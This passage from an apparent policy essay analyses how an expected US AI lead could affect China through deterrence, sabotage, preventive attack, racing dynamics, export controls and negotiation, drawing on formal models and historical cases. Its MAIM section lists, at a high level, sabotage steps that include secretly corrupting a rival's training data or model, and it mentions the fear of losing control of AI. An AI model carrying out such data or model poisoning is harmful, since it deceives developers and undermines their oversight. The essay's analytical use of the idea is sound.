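Fearon reaches a similar conclusion in the collection by Kreps and colleagues. He thinks that even a country with huge economic and conventional military advantages from AI could not safely invade a nuclear power, because a disarming strike is extremely complex and no country can rehearse it under real conditions. The defender can also respond with decoys, unpredictable movements, control systems kept off the internet, and other ways to deliver its weapons. Jim Mitre of RAND and the other editors praise this analysis as sober, but they add that belief in new capabilities can be as destabilising as the capabilities themselves.

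However, there are serious arguments that AI could undermine nuclear deterrence. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine AI that could reveal the positions of submarines, find mobile missile launchers or make missile defence work. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* argues that by the mid-2030s AI could make military hardware ten times cheaper to develop and produce. The leading state could then quickly build what it needed for a disarming strike, while a rival with weaker AI struggled to build countermeasures.

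This is a better argument than a general claim that superintelligence would find a way, because it explains how a lead in software could become a lead in weapons. It also implies a delay, since even if a superhuman AI researcher arrived in 2027, the United States would still have to design, build and deploy large numbers of sensors and interceptors. China would have time to see much of this and respond, perhaps with more missiles. By Powell's reasoning, a slower shift in power is less likely to cause war. Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept, however, that very fast AI progress could leave a country vulnerable for periods before it adapted.

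A lead could also let the United States do great harm to China without threatening its nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues call this "subnuclear dominance" and give the example of a cyberweapon that could suddenly destroy a country's critical infrastructure. Such a weapon would need no new factories, so it could be ready much sooner than a working missile shield. Winter-Levy acknowledges that nuclear deterrence doesn't end coercion. In public, China's minister of state security already expresses far more fear of American hacking and propaganda than of a disarming strike.

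In the model, China's nuclear weapons limit how far power can shift against it, which keeps Δ small. American nuclear weapons would make an attack very damaging to China, which keeps c large. Both effects give China reason to wait. A technology that made China's weapons useless would remove the protection they provide, but the United States could still retaliate against an attack. Even a Chinese leader who believed the most alarming forecasts would therefore have good reason to prefer an option well short of war.

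### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang think that governments will choose sabotage, and that the threat of it could keep the peace. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former head of Google, and Wang now leads Meta's AI work. They call their idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction that restrained the nuclear powers in the Cold War. In their account, no state would attempt to dominate AI because each would expect its rivals to sabotage the project.

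They describe a series of steps that a rival could take:

- Spies find out what the project is doing and where it is vulnerable.
- Insiders or hackers secretly corrupt its training data, its software or the model itself, so that the finished model performs badly.
- Hackers openly attack the cooling systems of its data centres or nearby power plants.
- Missiles or bombs destroy the data centres, although the authors think that this will probably be unnecessary.
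- The rival threatens targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Secret sabotage is attractive because training a large model often goes wrong anyway. A company whose new model disappoints may blame its own engineers. Such sabotage has been compared with Stuxnet, the computer worm that secretly damaged Iran's nuclear enrichment programme.

A variation on the earlier model shows why sabotage could tempt even a government that would never start a war. Suppose a shift in power would leave the rival with half a pie less in the second period, and sabotage has a 40 percent chance of preventing it. With δ = 0.9, sabotage is worth 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.18 of a pie to the rival. If the only downside is the risk of starting a war that destroys a whole pie, the rival expects to gain from sabotage as long as that risk is below 18 percent.

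Hendrycks and colleagues add a motive missing from the model. A rival may fear that the leader will lose control of its AI and endanger everyone. It would then have a reason to stop the project even if it completely trusted American intentions.

They also argue that the leader can't easily protect itself. Burying a very large data centre would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and push the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Even then, insiders and hackers could still compromise it. They recommend that states agree not to fortify their data centres, as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defences in 1972. They also want each state to make clear how it would respond to a dangerous project, and to build large data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people.

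#### Objections and replies

Deterrence fails if the rival can't see what the leader is doing. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, write that MAIM requires AI companies to be secure enough to keep out terrorists and criminals, but open enough for foreign governments to watch and sabotage them. They leave open whether companies will meet both conditions. They write that rivals can probably see and sabotage AI projects fairly easily while training takes many thousands of chips, but that this could change. They rate the risk of war under mutual threats of sabotage as high. Both work for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants an international halt to dangerous AI development.

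Hendrycks and colleagues argue that spying on most AI companies takes only one unknown flaw in an iPhone or in the messaging program Slack. They add that the threat of sabotage would give states a reason to accept inspections. This is plausible today, but a leader with better AI can find and fix flaws in its own systems faster. A trailing rival may therefore become less able to carry out sabotage as its reasons for doing so grow.

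*Against racing to AGI* (2025) supports deterrence because it would slow both sides, but also warns that if projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, only the threat of missile attack would remain, leaving the situation dangerously unstable. A state that foresaw this would have a reason to sabotage its rival's projects early, while quieter methods still worked.

Sabotage is also hard to use as a deterrent because it works best in secret, while deterrence depends on a clear threat. A leader that doesn't know why its models keep failing learns nothing about what its rivals will tolerate. It also struggles to deter the sabotage because, as Karl Mueller notes in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, a country can't credibly threaten to punish attacks if it may never find out who was responsible. Hendrycks and colleagues want each side's readiness to sabotage to be common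 knowledge, which would reduce misunderstandings. But a government that admitted to having agents inside American companies would soon lose them.

It is also unclear what should trigger an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish projects that threaten the balance of power from everyday AI services, and suggest that inspectors could tell them apart. But Anthropic uses its models both to write software for customers and to speed up its own research, so the difference may lie mainly in how the company uses them on a given day. A rival that waited for proof of a bid for dominance might act too late, but acting earlier would mean attacking the ordinary business of several large American companies.

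Some critics reject MAIM altogether. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* calls it compelling but proposes that the great powers rely on mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, treats MAIM as an example of hype about AI's effect on deterrence.

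Hendrycks and colleagues claim that MAIM already describes the situation between the AI powers. Events since then count against this, at least as an account of what restrains companies. Anthropic has roughly doubled its pace since October 2025, and several American companies openly say they want to build AI that outperforms people at nearly everything. Fear of sabotage has evidently not stopped them. China may well be able to disrupt their work, but deterrence also requires the other side to believe that China would do so, and Chinese leaders show little sign of thinking they need to intervene.

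### How likely an attack is

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race to superintelligence invites attack. They start from race advocates' assumptions that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this and want to survive. If so, China would see an American project as a threat to its existence. It might judge that it could keep a limited attack on data centres or chip factories from becoming a nuclear war, and prefer that risk to certain subjugation.

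They think the United States could avoid this danger only if it kept its progress secret, or if its rivals either believed they could win the race themselves or did not understand what superintelligence means. They consider secrecy unrealistic because of the energy, construction and people such a project would need. A race that China thought it could win would be so close that the United States would have no time to spare for safety. And if China has not grasped the importance of superintelligence, they argue, the United States has no reason to race.

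The evidence on Chinese views suggests that two of these conditions partly hold today. The leadership doesn't appear to expect superhuman AI within a few years, and some prominent Chinese scientists think their country can catch up. Either belief could change quickly. Katzke and Futerman also point out that China has less need to attack if it can keep pace by stealing American research, and may see force as its only option if American companies prevent theft. Their argument was about theft, but it also applies to distillation. American companies have good reasons to stop Chinese developers from copying their models, but stopping them would also remove a peaceful way for China to limit the gap.

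*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's theory to the same problem and also finds a significant risk, mainly because of the commitment problem. Katzke and Futerman offer some evidence from a war game in which countries that were behind in AI regularly ended up in direct military conflict. But the players in such a game accept from the start that AI will transform the balance of power, and it is far from clear that real leaders will.

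*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by RAND researchers Burdette and Demelash, treats those beliefs as central. It sets out the conditions that make preventive attacks more or less likely and applies them to AGI. Patell and Guest place the RAND study at the low end of opinion on how likely preventive war is, and Hendrycks and colleagues at the high end. The newsletter Import AI, discussing the study under its later title, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, concludes that the race could make war more likely if people believe in powerful AI. It also warns that advisers who explain to governments how important AI might become could make leaders more willing to attack.

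RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* says that uncertainty might make the pressure to act especially strong, but might also discourage leaders from taking great risks over a danger whose size and timing are unclear. The American decision in 1964 is an example of that caution. A Chinese leader would face much greater uncertainty, because nobody could say how much a given attack would delay American AI, which of several companies mattered most, or whether the finished technology would be decisive.

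The RAND view and Katzke and Futerman's are therefore more compatible than they first appear. Katzke and Futerman ask what China would do if it accepted the strongest claims about superintelligence, while the RAND researchers treat that acceptance as one of the uncertainties. For now, the lower estimate of the risk of attack is more convincing. An open attack on American territory would risk nuclear retaliation and could fail to stop several separate companies, and Chinese leaders do not yet describe the threat in such strong terms. These reasons apply much less to secret sabotage, which could look worthwhile to a government that was only moderately worried.

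An existing crisis could make a rival more likely to use open force. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that an AI race would worsen existing tensions and increase the chance that a crisis in the Taiwan Strait becomes a war. Taiwan also makes most of the advanced chips that American AI depends on. If China were already close to fighting over the island, it would have accepted many of the risks and losses of war for other reasons, and the chance to set back American AI could give it another reason to use force. President Johnson's advisers reasoned similarly in 1964, when they ruled out an unprovoked strike on China's nuclear sites but were prepared to consider one if a war had already begun.

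## Whether an expected lead makes rivals race harder

A rival that expects to fall far behind may also try harder to catch up. A large gap lowers its chance of winning, which makes further spending look wasteful, but it can also make losing look more dangerous, which makes spending look urgent. China's conduct in 2025 and 2026 shows some of both effects. Its companies spent far less on AI than American ones, partly because they couldn't buy enough chips, while the state worked hard to make chips at home and spread AI through the economy.

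### How a gap changes the effort each side makes

Economists study this problem with contest models, in which each side spends money to raise its chance of winning a prize. *Asymmetric Discouragement in Asymmetric Contests* (March and Sahm, 2016) uses a standard version. Suppose the leader spends x, the follower spends y, and each of the leader's dollars is k times as effective as each of the follower's. The leader then wins with probability kx / (kx + y). Both sides value the prize at R, and neither gets its money back.

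Each side keeps spending until one more dollar raises its expected winnings by exactly a dollar. For the leader, this means that R · ky / (kx + y)² = 1. For the follower, it means that R · kx / (kx + y)² = 1. Both equations can hold only if x = y, so the two sides spend the same amount even though they are unequal:

x = y = R · k / (k + 1)²

Equal rivals (k = 1) each spend 25% of the prize's value. If the follower's costs are ten times as high (k = 10), each spends about 8% (10/121). The follower cuts back because its money achieves little, and the leader does so because it will probably win anyway.

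Spending rises in proportion to R, so a prize three times as large brings both sides back to about 0.25. But a growing American lead would probably raise the stakes more for China, which might come to see defeat as a threat to the Party's survival, than for the United States. Solving the same equations with a different prize for each side gives:

| Follower's costs | Value of the prize | Leader spends | Follower spends | Follower's chance of winning |
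|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the leader's | 1 for both | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% |
| Ten times the leader's | 1 for both | 0.08 | 0.08 | 9% |
| Ten times the leader's | 3 for both | 0.25 | 0.25 | 9% |
| Ten times the leader's | 1 for the leader, 3 for the follower | 0.18 | 0.53 | 23% |

A frightened follower can spend twice as much as an equal rival would, even though it will probably lose. If the follower's stakes alone rise, they need to grow only 1.9-fold to restore its original spending.

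The model assumes a follower can always buy more effort at the same price. Chinese companies can't, because export controls limit the chips they can get, so a more frightened government might want to race harder but be unable to. The model also covers a single contest, whereas a projected lead means the follower's position will get worse. A follower whose costs are twice the leader's today would spend 0.22, but only 0.08 once its costs reached ten times the leader's, so if it has to choose when to make its main effort, it should do so early.

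Small changes in the assumptions can alter these results. *Hunting for the discouragement effect in contests* (Drugov and Ryvkin, 2020) shows that in some equally reasonable models, the stronger side works harder as the gap grows, and total effort rises. Experimental evidence suggests that a gap mainly discourages the weaker side. March and Sahm had 192 students in Munich compete for prizes by buying lottery tickets, and in some sessions gave one student in each pair twice as many tickets for the same money. In theory, both should then spend 11 percent less than equal opponents. The weaker students spent 10 percent less when the prize was small and 27 percent less when it was large, but the stronger students spent about the same as before.

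*Tournaments, Contestant Heterogeneity and Performance* (Brox and Goller, 2024) found something similar in 4,776 professional darts matches. As the gap in ability widened, the weaker player threw worse and the stronger one slightly better. Weaker players did better when they had the advantage of throwing first. By analogy, anything that makes the gap easier to close, such as distillation, may keep a follower trying.

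Higher stakes increased effort in Munich, where the weaker students spent about three and a half times as much when the prize was five times as large. But neither the students nor the darts players were competing for survival, so these studies are better evidence that a gap discourages effort than that fear can outweigh that effect.

### Trading safety for speed

A country can also race harder by taking fewer precautions. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Its score is c − s, because precautions slow a team down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster that is equally bad for everyone. A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 0 in a disaster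 and 1 − e if a rival succeeds. The number e, called enmity, measures how much a team minds losing.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. To draw level, the follower has to choose a safety level Δ below the leader's. Winning this way would be worth s − Δ to the follower, and letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The follower gives up if these are equal, which happens when

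s = Δ / e

In this model, the most safety the leader can maintain without losing its lead equals the size of that lead divided by the level of enmity. With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.5, its safety level is 0.6, and the chance of disaster is 40 percent. If the lead doubles to 0.6, the leader can take every precaution. But if enmity also doubles, to 1, because the follower finds defeat intolerable, the chance of disaster is 40 percent again. A larger lead makes the race safer only if it grows proportionally faster than the follower's fear of losing.

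Armstrong and colleagues cap enmity at 1, the level at which a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster. A government that expected a victorious rival to destroy it might consider defeat worse than a disaster. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds, by a different method, that when the winner takes nearly everything, competitors may rush to deploy AI even though they expect to lose by doing so.

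#### Why knowing more can be dangerous

In *Racing to the Precipice*, teams are safest when nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own. Take two teams with enmity of 1 whose capabilities are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2. The model then gives these chances of disaster:

| What the teams know | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| Nothing about either team's capability | 0% |
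| Only their own capability | 33% |
| Both teams' capabilities | 42% |

A team that knows only its own capability takes risks if it is weak, so the winner is reckless only when both teams are weak. When each team can also see the other's capability, the winner is reckless whenever the two are close, which happens more often than both being weak. However, Armstrong and colleagues find that seeing each other's capabilities can be safer when enmity is low and the teams differ little in capability.

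*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) revises this result by adding luck. In its model, a state that leads its rival by g points wins with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−mg)), where e is now the usual mathematical constant and m measures how decisive a small lead is. In the plotted example, once m exceeds about 6, the race is more dangerous if the states know both sides' capabilities than if they don't. When m is 6, a lead of 0.1 gives a 65 percent chance of winning, and a lead of 0.5 gives 95 percent. When m is lower, luck matters more and openness is safer, because rivals that discover a wide gap compete less and close rivals gain less by cutting corners.

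AI could be on either side of that threshold. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that states probably see a race as more decisive when they expect quick progress and know how to achieve it. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons. By 1942, the estimates had narrowed enough for the American government to forecast when a bomb would be ready, and the government then greatly increased its spending. Forecasts that AI will take over AI research in 2027 could have a similar effect on governments that believe them.

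#### When a follower gives up

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe argue in *Safety Not Guaranteed* that a weak or only moderately hostile follower won't use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader, but a very hostile follower that is fairly close behind will cut corners to get ahead. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) similarly describes a leader that can pause and a follower that is tempted to take risks. On this view, China would be most dangerous when it is moderately far behind the United States and has a real but shrinking chance of winning.

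During the Cold War, the United States thought it was far behind the Soviet Union in long-range missiles and didn't give up. In 1957 the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds by 1959, and the United States responded with a rapid build-up. By 1961, when it learned its estimates had been wrong, it had 40 long-range missiles and the Soviet Union had four. By 1965 the United States had more than 1,000. Emery-Xu and colleagues blame secrecy, since Soviet leaders boasted of missiles without proving they had them. But the United States also had the money and industry to catch up quickly. China has plenty of both but lacks advanced chips, so it might find it harder to respond in the same way.

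*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment on how people behave when they fall behind. Pairs of players repeatedly chose between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps but raised their own risk of a setback. Neither raising the maximum risk from 60 to 90 percent nor players' general attitude to risk made a significant difference to how often they chose the unsafe option, so both of the researchers' preregistered predictions failed.

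The researchers then looked for other patterns and found that the odds of a player choosing the unsafe option were about 1.8 times as high after their opponent had done so. If both players had just chosen the safe option, each step behind also raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third, but this result was barely statistically significant and disappeared when the analysis left out how players had behaved in the first round. The experiment is therefore better evidence that people copy a reckless opponent than that falling behind makes them reckless.

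### How China has tried to catch up

If fear of falling behind had overcome discouragement in China, its spending on AI should have risen sharply. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for the commission that advises Congress on economic and security relations with China, cites Bloomberg Intelligence estimates that Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google invested at least $350 billion in AI in 2025, while China's main cloud companies invested less than $40 billion. Bloomberg Intelligence expected the Chinese figure to stay flat in 2026. Bank of America estimated that China spent up to $98 billion in 2025, which is still less than a third of the four American companies' total.

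China's low spending looks like the behavior of the discouraged follower in the contest model, but a shortage of chips would produce the same pattern. What China does where American rules don't stop it can help tell the two explanations apart. Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia have offered to cut cloud companies' electricity bills by as much as half. The government also pays for some companies' access to AI models, and the national AI fund invested in DeepSeek. A government that had given up would have little reason to do this. The lack of chips therefore probably explains more of the low spending than discouragement does, although Chinese companies also have less capital.

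#### Chips at home and abroad

China's determination is clearest in its chip programme. Huawei is trying to replace foreign suppliers throughout the chip industry and already runs large data centres with its own chips. DeepSeek is moving its models to Huawei's chips. Switching chips takes engineers' time and may slow a company down at first. That is a poor use of scarce staff for a company that wants the best possible model next year, but it makes more sense for one that expects to compete for a decade and fears losing its foreign supply.

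Chinese companies also rented many chips in foreign data centres. After the United States tightened the rules on these rentals in 2026, Z.ai reportedly delayed new models and Tencent said it would slow its training. In late November, Tom's Hardware blamed Chinese developers' growing difficulties on export controls, chip systems that are still maturing and the American crackdown on distillation. These delays show that a follower can fall further behind even when it wants to race.

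The Chinese government has not taken the most obvious step to offset the country's compute shortage. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (spring 2026) points out that China had made no concerted effort to pool its companies' compute, which a serious state project to build AGI would need. *America First Meets Safety First* (Brundage and Werner, 2025) lists pooling compute among the steps China might take if its leaders thought American AI threatened their rule, along with cutting corners on safety and bringing forward plans to invade Taiwan. Brundage and Werner thought in April 2025 that Chinese leaders did not yet see AI this way.

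They also thought that a frightened China could build a 5 to 10 gigawatt data centre much faster than the United States could, though China would still need the chips to fill it.

#### The choice of open weights

A follower that is unlikely to win one contest can put its effort into another. Most leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights and charge low prices. By March 2026, developers had made more than 100,000 modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored the same as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on Artificial Analysis's index in January and cost a quarter as much to use.

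Luong argues that wide use helps Chinese companies improve their models, which then attract more users. Factories and robots that run these models also produce data that American companies would struggle to get. Export controls do little to stop this, because using a model takes far less compute than training one at the frontier. If Luong is right, China is racing hard, but partly to get its models widely used.

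Luong leaves open whether China chose this strategy freely or because it lacked chips. Recent events suggest that it was largely out of necessity. Openness helps a company that is behind attract users and outside help, but a company near the lead has more to lose by giving its work away. China's draft export rules of October 2026 would restrict models that rank among the world's top ten, so the government seems to value openness less as Chinese models improve.

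In theory, complete openness could end a race. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three companies that share the risk of a catastrophe. When they compete, they take 18 months to get from AI that automates programming to AI that outperforms top human experts, compared with 69 months under a common rule that serves their joint interests. If every company published its findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace of the common rule.

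These durations are not forecasts, because they depend on an assumed 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed. The model also shows why Chinese openness has not had this effect. American companies can learn from Chinese models while keeping their own best work secret, so they still gain by moving faster.

### Whether export controls backfired

Critics say that export controls pushed China to make the chips it used to buy. *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a 2025 essay in the Cairo Review, argues that the controls have also cost chip companies in the United States and allied countries hundreds of billions of dollars. It cites DeepSeek and Huawei as evidence that the United States can't stop China from keeping pace. Brundage and Werner agree that the controls led Chinese researchers to use chips more efficiently, but conclude that on balance the controls slowed China down. They think the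 controls can only delay China in getting very powerful AI.

The two sides are partly measuring different things. Controls can increase the number of chips China makes and still reduce the number it has. They can also make its engineers more efficient while leaving them with weaker models than they would have built with more chips. Critics often cite DeepSeek's R1 model, which shows that good engineers can do a lot with limited compute but not what the same engineers would have done with more. By Luong's figures, among the leading models of 2025, xAI's Grok 4 used about 33 times as much training compute as Alibaba's Qwen3-Max.

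China's drive for self-reliance also began before the controls. Brundage and Werner note that it had invested heavily in an independent chip industry for a decade, and the United States introduced its broad restrictions only in October 2022. The controls can therefore explain only progress beyond what China would have made anyway.

A rough calculation suggests that export controls have reduced China's compute so far. The Institute for Progress expects China to have 8.8 million H100-equivalents in 2027, only about 3.1 million of them from Chinese designs. Even if the controls caused China to make all of those, they still reduced its total if they kept out more than 3.1 million foreign ones. The Council on Foreign Relations has considered a case in which the United States exports three million H200s, each roughly as fast as an H100, in a single year. Without the controls, Chinese companies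 would probably have bought more than 3.1 million over five years, given how much trouble they took to smuggle and rent chips.

The controls could still backfire later if they help China build an advanced chip industry several years sooner. China could then eventually have more compute than if it had kept buying from Nvidia, and the United States would have lost its leverage. Beijing's hesitation over the H200s that Washington offered in 2026 supports this concern, since relaxing the rules may not win back a government that has decided a supplier is unreliable.

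To settle the dispute, analysts would have to compare China's total compute and best models with those it would have had without the controls. Nobody can observe that alternative, but it would help to compare Chinese production of AI chips with that of other advanced products that China also wants to make for itself but can still buy freely. If both have grown at the same rate since 2022, the controls did little to speed up self-reliance.

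Analysts can also compare Chinese companies with each other, since the tighter rules on renting should hurt DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai more than their larger rivals. If the three smaller companies lose ground during 2027, the controls are slowing them down. If they switch to Huawei chips and keep their position, the critics' argument becomes much stronger. The larger companies also have more money, so analysts should look at how each company's position changes after the new rules, not just at who is ahead.

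### The American reaction to DeepSeek

A leader can also race harder when it thinks a follower is catching up. In the contest model, reducing the follower's disadvantage from tenfold to twofold raises the leader's spending from 0.08 to 0.22. The United States reacted this way when the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik in 1957. President Eisenhower made speed a priority for the American satellite programme only after the Soviet launch, and the first American satellite followed within four months.

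DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, the day President Trump took office. The model performed nearly as well as leading American ones and had needed much less compute. Trump said it "should be a wake-up call" for American companies, but added that Americans would benefit from DeepSeek's more efficient methods. Three months later, his administration banned exports of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China to comply with earlier controls.

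David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said R1 showed that Trump had been right to revoke President Biden's executive order on AI, which Sacks thought had held American companies back. But Trump revoked the order the day R1 came out, so the model can hardly have been the reason. Sacks was using it to justify a policy the administration already wanted. The four largest American investors in AI also increased their spending after R1, from at least $350 billion in 2025 to a planned $650 billion in 2026. Concern about China may have contributed, but these companies were also competing with one another and expected many more customers.

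American companies had been promoting the idea of a race for years. According to Transformer, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project", and that OpenAI needed billions in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. The day after Trump's inauguration, Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the president that America had to win "the AI war". OpenAI's proposals for the administration's AI plan mentioned China more than 30 times and cited the country to support requests for more data centres and looser copyright rules.

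Some of these executives may sincerely fear China, and they were right that Chinese developers were good enough to compete. But the executives also gain from government contracts and lighter regulation, so their claims about Chinese intentions are weak evidence. Transformer itself gets most of its money from a foundation that has also funded supporters of export controls, and it discloses this connection.

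American talk of a race has also affected the debate in China. The administration's AI plan, published in July 2025 a few days before a major AI conference in Shanghai, opens with the statement that the United States is racing "to achieve global dominance" in AI. Samm Sacks, an American specialist on Chinese technology policy, was in Shanghai for the conference. A Chinese participant at one meeting said the plan made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety rules.

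## Whether an expected lead brings rivals to negotiate

A rival that expects to fall behind can also ask for limits on the technology while it still has something to offer in return. In 1921 and 1922, Britain and Japan accepted limits on their battleships instead of trying to match a huge American building programme. The Soviet Union, by contrast, rejected American terms for controlling atomic energy in 1946 and tested its own bomb three years later. Between May and November 2026, the United States and China agreed to discuss the risks of AI, to set up a channel for serious incidents and, according to the American side, to keep humans involved in major military decisions. Neither country agreed to limit its AI's capabilities.

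### The case for widening the gap first

In a Council on Foreign Relations article written before the May 2026 Beijing summit, McGuire argues that China will accept no meaningful limits on AI as long as it thinks it can catch up and doesn't expect the United States to punish it for cheating. He puts China about eight months behind. In his view, its government worries much more about falling further behind than about terrorists with dangerous models, and treats safety talks as a way to get American technology.

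McGuire's main evidence is the only official US-China dialogue on AI of the Biden years, held in Geneva in 2024. The Americans sent technical experts to explain the risks both countries faced, and the Chinese sent diplomats who complained about export controls. In a Sandia National Laboratories study, *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, Camp and Bachman (2025) also call the results modest. The most important result came that November, when President Biden and Xi agreed that AI should not control nuclear weapons. McGuire thinks this pledge was sensible but doubts it will lead to more, because he sees no other military use of AI that both governments would willingly give up.

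McGuire describes three ways to change China's position. The United States could loosen its export controls, let China catch up, and hope that China then keeps its promises and doesn't turn its stronger AI against America. It could apply "maximum pressure" by closing every loophole in the controls to widen the American lead, while limiting talks to safety. Or it could wait for an AI disaster that frightens China's leaders as much as the Cuban Missile Crisis frightened American and Soviet ones.

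McGuire considers only the second responsible, and thinks it could extend the American lead from eight months to 18 or 24. In his view, a Chinese government that saw a wide, fast-growing gap and felt threatened by American AI would welcome even modest limits on what the United States could build. China would have little to bargain with, but he expects it to keep its word because the United States could use its superior AI to detect cheating.

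The plan therefore ends with the United States limiting its own AI. McGuire says much more about how to build the lead than about why an American government would later agree to those limits.

### What a larger lead changes

A simple model shows why McGuire's plan might work. Suppose two countries are racing for an advantage worth 1. The leader thinks it will win with probability p, and the follower thinks the leader will win with probability q. Racing harms the leader by c and the follower by d, including the risk of a disaster. A deal would give the leader a share s of the advantage and the follower the rest.

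The leader accepts the deal if s is at least p − c, and the follower accepts if s is at most q + d. Some deal can satisfy both only if

p − q ≤ c + d

A deal is possible if the two sides roughly agree about who would win, or if both strongly dislike racing. A larger lead that both sides recognise gives the leader better terms but does not affect whether a deal is possible.

| Situation | p | q | c and d | Least the leader accepts | Most the follower concedes | Is a deal possible? |
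|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small gap, and the follower expects to catch up | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.1 each | 0.70 | 0.60 | No |
| Large gap that both sides recognise | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.1 each | 0.80 | 0.95 | Yes |
| Large gap, and the leader is sure of winning at no cost | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0 and 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.95 | No |
| Small gap, but both sides fear a disaster | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.2 each | 0.60 | 0.70 | Yes |

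McGuire's plan is to move the countries from the first row to the second by persuading China that it can't catch up. The danger is that the United States ends up in the third row instead. In the fourth row, a frightening accident could make a deal possible even if the gap doesn't change, which is McGuire's third way.

The model assumes both countries would keep the deal. But because of the commitment problem, a follower might doubt that a much stronger leader would keep it, and would then concede less than the table suggests.

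### Objections to waiting for a larger lead

A country that is far behind may refuse any agreement that would keep it there. McGuire himself notes that Chinese military strategists describe arms control as a struggle in which great powers protect their advantages, and that they think Soviet concessions contributed to the Soviet Union's decline. Leaders who hear this from their advisers could easily see an American offer as a trap if it came when China was two years behind. China has also long refused to join American and Russian talks on limiting nuclear arsenals, arguing that its own arsenal is much smaller.

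In January 1964, when the United States had many more long-range missiles than the Soviet Union, President Johnson proposed a verified freeze on missiles and bombers. The Soviet government turned it down and kept building. It agreed to limit its missile launchers only in 1972, after it had caught up.

McGuire's own example from the Cold War is consistent with this. Nine months after the Cuban Missile Crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline and to stop testing nuclear weapons above ground. The Soviet Union was still far behind, so a large gap did not prevent agreement. But neither agreement limited the number of weapons. A weaker state may accept better communication and a ban on some dangerous practices but refuse limits on its strength until it has caught up.

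The leader may also lose interest in a deal as its lead grows, because it has less to fear from the follower and more to give up. On 8 September 2026, Treasury Secretary Bessent said that the United States couldn't pause because China wouldn't. If China fell two years behind, this argument against pausing would be much weaker, but American officials would also have less need for limits on Chinese models. Trump has said that "whoever wins SI wins", and a president who believes this has the most reason to continue when victory looks closest.

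However, a lead over China doesn't protect Americans from their own AI. A government that feared losing control of its models would still want to slow down, and a large lead would make that safer. This is why Amodei wants democracies to get far ahead before they slow their development. But the United States could then slow down on its own, at least for a while, so this argument mainly supports American restraint and does little to show how to get limits on China.

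Widening the gap also takes time. If the United States started eight months ahead and doubled its speed while China kept its old pace, China would be 18 calendar months behind after 28 months and 24 months behind after 40. If export controls also halved China's speed, those gaps would still take about 19 and 27 months to open. Starting from late 2026, the United States would reach an 18-month lead, McGuire's smallest target, in mid-2028 at the earliest. The AI Futures Project expects AI to replace the best human researchers in 2027, so by mid-2028 American companies might already have passed the point when limits would have been most useful.

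A projected American lead can change China's behaviour before the gap reaches 18 months, but only if China believes the projection. Chinese officials may doubt it, because they have heard for years that export controls would leave them far behind.

China also has bargaining power outside AI. VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) reports that in November China extended its suspension of a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, but only until 27 January 2027. American companies need these minerals for semiconductors and weapons. China announced the ban in December 2024, and many saw it as retaliation for tighter American chip controls. Maximum pressure could therefore lead China to cut off supplies, and McGuire probably underestimates how much China could demand in return for an agreement.

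### The Washington Naval Conference

The Washington Naval Conference of 1921–22 is the best historical evidence that an expected lead can bring rivals to negotiate. After the First World War, Britain still had the largest navy, but the United States was building 15 capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) and could have overtaken Britain by finishing them. Britain had large war debts, and Japan was already spending about a third of its government budget on its navy.

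Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, opened the conference on 12 November 1921 with an unexpectedly specific offer. The United States would scrap 30 capital ships, including all 15 under construction, on which it had already spent more than $330 million. In exchange, Britain would give up 19 ships and Japan 17, including some they were about to start building.

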